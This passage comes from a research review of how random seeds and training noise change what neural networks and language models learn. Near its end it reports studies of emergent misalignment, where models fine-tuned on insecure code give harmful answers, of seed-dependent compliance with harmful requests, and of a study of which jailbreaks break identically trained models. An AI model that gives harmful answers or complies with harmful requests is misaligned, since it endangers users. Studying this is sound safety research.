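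Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on the two CIFAR-10 networks with a full-length training run after each split, and got the same results. But ResNet-50 settled into a basin later when measured by training error than by test error, and the Inception-v3 copies still had a barrier in training error between them at every split they tried.

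The early part of training matters even when the later noise is identical. Yunis split runs at the same point and gave the branches the same later data order. Branches from different early runs were still not connected by a straight low-loss line.

Two networks in the same basin can compute different functions. The ResNet-20 copies that split at step 2,000 finished more than half as far apart as a network travels during training. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the number of images that two copies classified differently was generally about the same whether they split early or late. Later noise could therefore still move a network between connected solutions that are equally good, and might change which cue it uses. Frankle and colleagues did not test whether the cue changes, because they used only ordinary images.

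### One changed weight is enough

The copies in those experiments received different noise until the end of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all such differences by training two copies on the same batches and the same altered images, with deterministic computation. They changed one copy slightly at a chosen moment and measured the barrier at the end of training.

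When two copies of a ResNet-20 were trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight in one copy at the start was enough to produce a barrier between them. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a different reordering might have lowered them.

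One step on the same batch multiplies a small difference between two copies, along a direction of curvature h, by about 1 − ηh, the same factor that applies to a displacement from a minimum. The difference therefore grows when h is above 2/η or negative. Negative curvature, where the loss bends downward, does not occur in a linear model with a standard loss. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit in linear classifiers changed no test predictions, whereas adding one hidden layer was enough for the instability to appear. At a growth rate of 1% per step, a difference of one ten-billionth would reach size 1 in about 2,300 steps. However, the formula describes only small differences, and Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training.

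Removing SGD noise does not make outcomes reproducible in practice, because even with full-batch gradient descent, a rounding difference between two machines early in training could lead a run to a different solution. Researchers can make the GPU routines deterministic, which slowed training by about 15% in tests by Summers and Dinneen. The same program with the same seeds then gives the same network, but that network is only one of a wide range that training could have produced, so repeating the run exactly would not show whether another run would use a different cue.

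Several changes made the outcome less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues obtained lower barriers by raising the learning rate slowly over a longer period at the start of training, using larger batches, and making the network wider and shallower. Adam and weight decay raised the barriers. Combining the longer warm-up with the wider network helped further but did not eliminate the instability. Lower learning rates might also help, though they would slow training. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that at the learning rate that trained a network fastest, nearly all initial weights led to runs that were sensitive to small changes.

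These results are consistent with the theorem that label noise moves identical copies along the same path. The theorem covers training with small learning rates that starts near a set of perfect fits, whereas most of the amplification happens before the network has fitted the data.

### More pretraining does not always help

Pretrained networks are much less sensitive to changes than randomly initialized ones. In tests by Kwok and colleagues, a ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 usually stayed in the same basin after changes that would have separated copies of a randomly initialized network. It was also more stable than a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, so stability depends on the tasks as well as on the amount of pretraining.

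In language models, longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. The researchers fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two tasks that ask whether one text answers or implies another, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They found a similar trend in OLMo, a larger language model, fine-tuned on math problems. They suspect that long pretraining fits the pretraining text too closely and leaves the model brittle, but they did not test this explanation.

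A shared pretrained model therefore does not guarantee a shared basin, as the text classifiers of Juneja and colleagues also showed.

### When the last batches matter most

In one set of experiments, data order clearly contributed more than initialization to differences between runs. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. They measured fairness by how much the true and false positive rates differed between men and women.

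They followed this measure from the 100th to the 300th pass through the data, with 50 runs per setting. When runs shared a data order but had different initial weights, their fairness scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When runs shared initial weights but not a data order, the correlation was 0.04. Results were similar on an employment task and on classifying smiles in photographs.

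Fairness depended mostly on the latest batches. When 1,000 checkpoints with different histories were trained on the same sequence of batches, their fairness scores became similar within one pass over the data. Rearranging the examples for a single pass, so that its last batches contained equal numbers of high- and low-earning women, made the predictions about as fair as those from standard methods designed to improve fairness.

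In these networks, the scores varied about as much between passes through the data in one run as between separate runs, so data order did not permanently fix the outcome. Predictions changed most often for high-earning women, the smallest group in the training data. If reliance on a cue fluctuated in the same way, stopping one pass later could change it. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training would probably reduce the influence of the last batches.

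### Attributions in language models

In most recent pretraining experiments, either training noise or initialization alone can produce much of the variation between runs, but few experiments have enough runs to compare the two. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Each standard deviation comes from five runs, so its margin of error is roughly a third of its value, far larger than the differences between the three.

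*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens varied greatly across seeds, and still varied substantially when only the initialization changed.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public collection of repeated runs, contains 50 runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. It cannot separate the effects of training noise from those of initialization because each seed changed both the data order and the initial weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used related 160-million-parameter runs in which only the data order or only the initial weights changed. The kinds of text that contributed most at each stage of training were broadly the same in all of these runs. Data order may have mattered slightly more,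 but the evidence for that comes mainly from one run.

One result suggests that tiny differences between runs do not always grow into the full variation seen across seeds. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), repeating a 79-million-parameter run with the same seed changed its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 39.54 to 39.50, while the standard deviation across three seeds was about 2.25. The run was repeated only once, and two models with the same perplexity can still answer individual questions differently.

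## How differently do language models generalize when only the seed changes?

Language models that differ only in their random seed usually score almost the same on the kinds of text they were trained on, but can follow different rules on other kinds. How much they differ depends on the model and on how clearly the training data favor one rule. Most experiments change the initial weights and the order of the examples together, so they don't show how much of the difference SGD noise causes.

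### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the pretrained model BERT 100 times on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the added output layer and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set of 9,815 held-out examples.

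The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, the test designed to expose shortcuts. A shortcut such as checking for shared words gives the right answer on half of its 30 kinds of sentence pair and the wrong answer on the other half. The copies scored similarly on most kinds. They differed most on pairs in which the second sentence rearranges words from the first but does not follow from it. Accuracy on these pairs as a group ranged from 5% to 55% across copies.

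In one kind of pair, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across copies. A copy that always relied on shared words would score 0%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copy did only somewhat better than that.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach. Juneja and colleagues later found separate basins among such classifiers, which is consistent with this explanation. Because the seed changed both the output layer's initialization and the data order, the result does not isolate the effect of SGD noise.

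### How much variation to expect by chance

Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to test whether some seeds produce better models, and split the test images in half. After long training, the classifier with the highest score on one half was no better than average on the other. Errors on different images were nearly independent across runs, with each image having its own probability of being misclassified.

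If a fraction ε of runs gets an example wrong, independent errors give the accuracy on n examples a variance of

(average of ε(1 − ε)) / n.

If each run gets an example wrong with probability ε, two runs differ in whether they get it right with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so we can estimate the variance in accuracy due to chance from how often runs disagree. Pairs of McCoy and colleagues' classifiers gave different labels to 6.9% of the MNLI examples. That implies a standard deviation of at most 0.19 percentage points, and 100 such runs would span about 0.9 points. The actual span was 1.2 points, so chance could account for most of it.

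Independent errors on individual examples cannot explain how much the runs differ on HANS. Even on a test of only 1,000 examples, such errors would make the accuracies of 100 runs span about 8 points at most, but the accuracies spanned 66 points on the examples with swapped subjects and objects.

Models with similar accuracy can also give different answers on familiar data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.24 points, but two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions.

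Jordan found real differences in quality between runs on shifted test sets, such as the sketches described earlier, and also when training is unstable. Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each model on a small paraphrase task, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-base, the version McCoy and colleagues used, and 2.08 points for the larger BERT-large.

A high learning rate can also make runs differ more. In Jordan's image experiments, a rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the least variation. Doubling it to 1.0 increased the estimated variance of true accuracy about fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not add much of this variance. These runs changed every source of randomness at once, so they show the learning rate's effect on total variation, not on variation from SGD noise alone.

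### Variation without random initial weights

D'Amour and colleagues use *underspecification* to describe cases where models can satisfy a training objective equally well but behave differently out of distribution. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a clear case when they fine-tuned a language model that transcribes speech on 460 hours of recordings, using six seeds. The models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The model with the lowest error on recordings from the training source had the highest error on Common Voice.

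This experiment comes closer than most to isolating SGD noise. Every trained weight started from the same value in all six runs, which rules out initialization and leaves data order, dropout and small numerical differences as possible causes of the variation. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated four runs without dropout, the spread in their main fairness measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, was still 78% as large, and the spread in three other measures was 92–96% as large. Data order is therefore the most likely main cause, although the numerical differences remained.

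Training for three passes through the same recordings instead of one increased the spread between runs by a factor of 1.2 on the main measure and 1.7 on a measure of accent fairness. If noise were moving every run toward the same solution, we would expect longer training to bring the runs closer together. A larger and more varied training set of 960 hours reduced the spread on most measures but did not eliminate it.

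### Differences that begin in pretraining

Sellam and colleagues pretrained MultiBERTs, a collection of BERT models, from different seeds, which let researchers test whether differences from pretraining survive fine-tuning. According to Yang and Park, this work and that of D'Amour and colleagues both found that the pretraining seed still matters after fine-tuning, but neither isolated the cause. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, report that measures of bias shifted with the pretraining seed in these studies. On ordinary task predictions, however, changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement than changing the fine-tuning seed.

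Yang and Park studied the question with 278 small transformers that differed in their initial weights and data order. The training data contained statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but no coordinates. The models' final losses fell within a 5% band.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test combined cities from both groups. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Models that failed the test and models that passed it had fitted the fine-tuning task equally well.

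Small differences in pretraining loss do not explain this range. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 most accurate. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each had first reached the same pretraining loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

Changing only the order of the fine-tuning examples tested the influence of SGD noise during fine-tuning. In 43 randomly chosen models, each fine-tuned with ten data orders, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy. Data order could still matter for models near the boundary between success and failure. One of them scored from 0.09 to 0.31, depending only on data order.

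This comparison isolates noise in fine-tuning but not in pretraining. For pretraining, the crossed experiment described earlier showed that the combination of initialization and data order matters. The best original model scored 0.41, while models with its initial weights and other data orders averaged only 0.15, and models with its data order and other initial weights averaged 0.18.

To find out what the successful models had gained in pretraining, Yang and Park tried to transfer it. They trained two poor models to match a good one's internal representations of the text, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Test accuracy rose from near chance to 0.28 and 0.27. When they instead trained the poor models to match the good model's predictions, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the models' predictions became more alike.

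The transfer also worked in Pythia, a family of language models with ten public pretraining runs at each of the two sizes tested. The models learned which city each of several hundred invented people lived in and which country each city was in, and were then tested on which country each person lived in. Among the models with 160 million parameters, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32. Matching a deep layer of the weakest model to that of a stronger one raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that matched the weak model to its own earlier representations reached 0.26. Matching an early layer gave no benefit beyond the control. The 410-million-parameter models gave similar results.

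Models with nearly the same predictions can therefore respond differently to later training, as the language models of Liu and colleagues also did.

### Runs that commit to one rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied an exact tie between two rules of grammar. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. Every training question was consistent with both of these rules:

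- the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front;
- the hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause and is correct in English.

The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

The researchers trained models from 50 seeds on each version of the data. All the models perfectly formed questions like those in training. The rule they learned depended largely on a second task, copying statements, which gave no direct information about how to form questions. Most models learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, but none of the 50 did when no copied statement had such a clause.

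Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome less predictable. Some runs settled on the linear rule and got every disputed question wrong, while others settled on the hierarchical rule and got every one right. The rest kept oscillating between the rules during 300,000 training steps, although their training loss and their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady. High variety in sentence structure helped models commit to a rule, low variety led them to memorize particular patterns, and intermediate variety made them unstable.

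The oscillation means training can keep changing the rule a model uses without affecting its score on ordinary questions. But Qin and colleagues did not vary data order and initial weights separately, so we can't tell whether minibatch noise causes the oscillation or determines where it stops.

Runs that differ only in seed can also split into a group that succeeds at a task and a group that fails. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, some runs had high accuracy and the rest had low accuracy. Once the models were large enough for some runs to succeed, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could instead see a sudden jump in ability.

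A few seeds may miss a cluster. If 20% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail about half the time. Averages can also mislead when runs fall into two distant groups, because there may be no run that scores near the average.

Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each setting. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to 0%. At 10% the runs split into two clusters, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times larger reached that level consistently at 10%.

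The low-scoring runs had failed to learn the answer format in their training data, so the two clusters were not equally good solutions. The solutions to the addition task were closer to equally good, because even one-layer models, which never succeeded on the longer numbers, were perfect at the trained lengths. Neither experiment separates the effect of SGD noise from that of the initial weights.

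### Safety-relevant behavior after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for it in 12 open models with two seeds each. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then scored both versions' answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored in the five models where the difference was significant on at least one seed.

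| Model | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

A single run could therefore lead a developer to the wrong conclusion about three of these models. But a significant result on only one seed doesn't prove that the two runs differ, and two seeds are too few to measure how much results vary across seeds. The experiment also doesn't isolate SGD noise. Each run lasted only 43 steps, which by the earlier estimates is far too short for slow drift along a set of perfect fits.

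In a related test, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the original learning rate. Misalignment fell by 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. But a smaller learning rate also changes the model less, so this result does not show that it selects a safer solution among equally good ones. Stopping early had a similar benefit in the open models, because they learned most of the coding task before misalignment appeared.

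Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked more directly for safer solutions with the same training loss. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule clearly improved alignment at a similar or lower loss. They compared schedules rather than seeds, and used only one model and dataset.

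Seeds can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and dataset. In the most variable case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Some of this variation came from randomness in generating the answers rather than from training.

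In 150 safety-trained models, Chang and colleagues found that which requests a model refused depended far more on its pretraining run than on the order of examples in its safety training. They also found that two pretraining runs that shared only their initial weights or only their data order were no more alike than runs that shared neither.

### Behaviors that hold across seeds

Models trained with different seeds don't always differ much on unfamiliar data, because some choices between cues or rules that fit the training data equally well hardly vary. Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers ranked cues in nearly the same order in every run. All 50 of Qin and colleagues' models failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the training data included no copied statements that encouraged it.

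In one experiment, changing the seed affected how reliably models followed formatting instructions but not which language they reasoned in. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek, using three seeds that changed both the data order and the initial weights of the added adapters. Accuracy on a Greek test was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. All three models reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did. The training examples contained Greek reasoning, so they determined the language directly and left no equally good alternatives for the seed to select among. The models failed to use the requested answer format on 10%, 41% and 3% of the questions.
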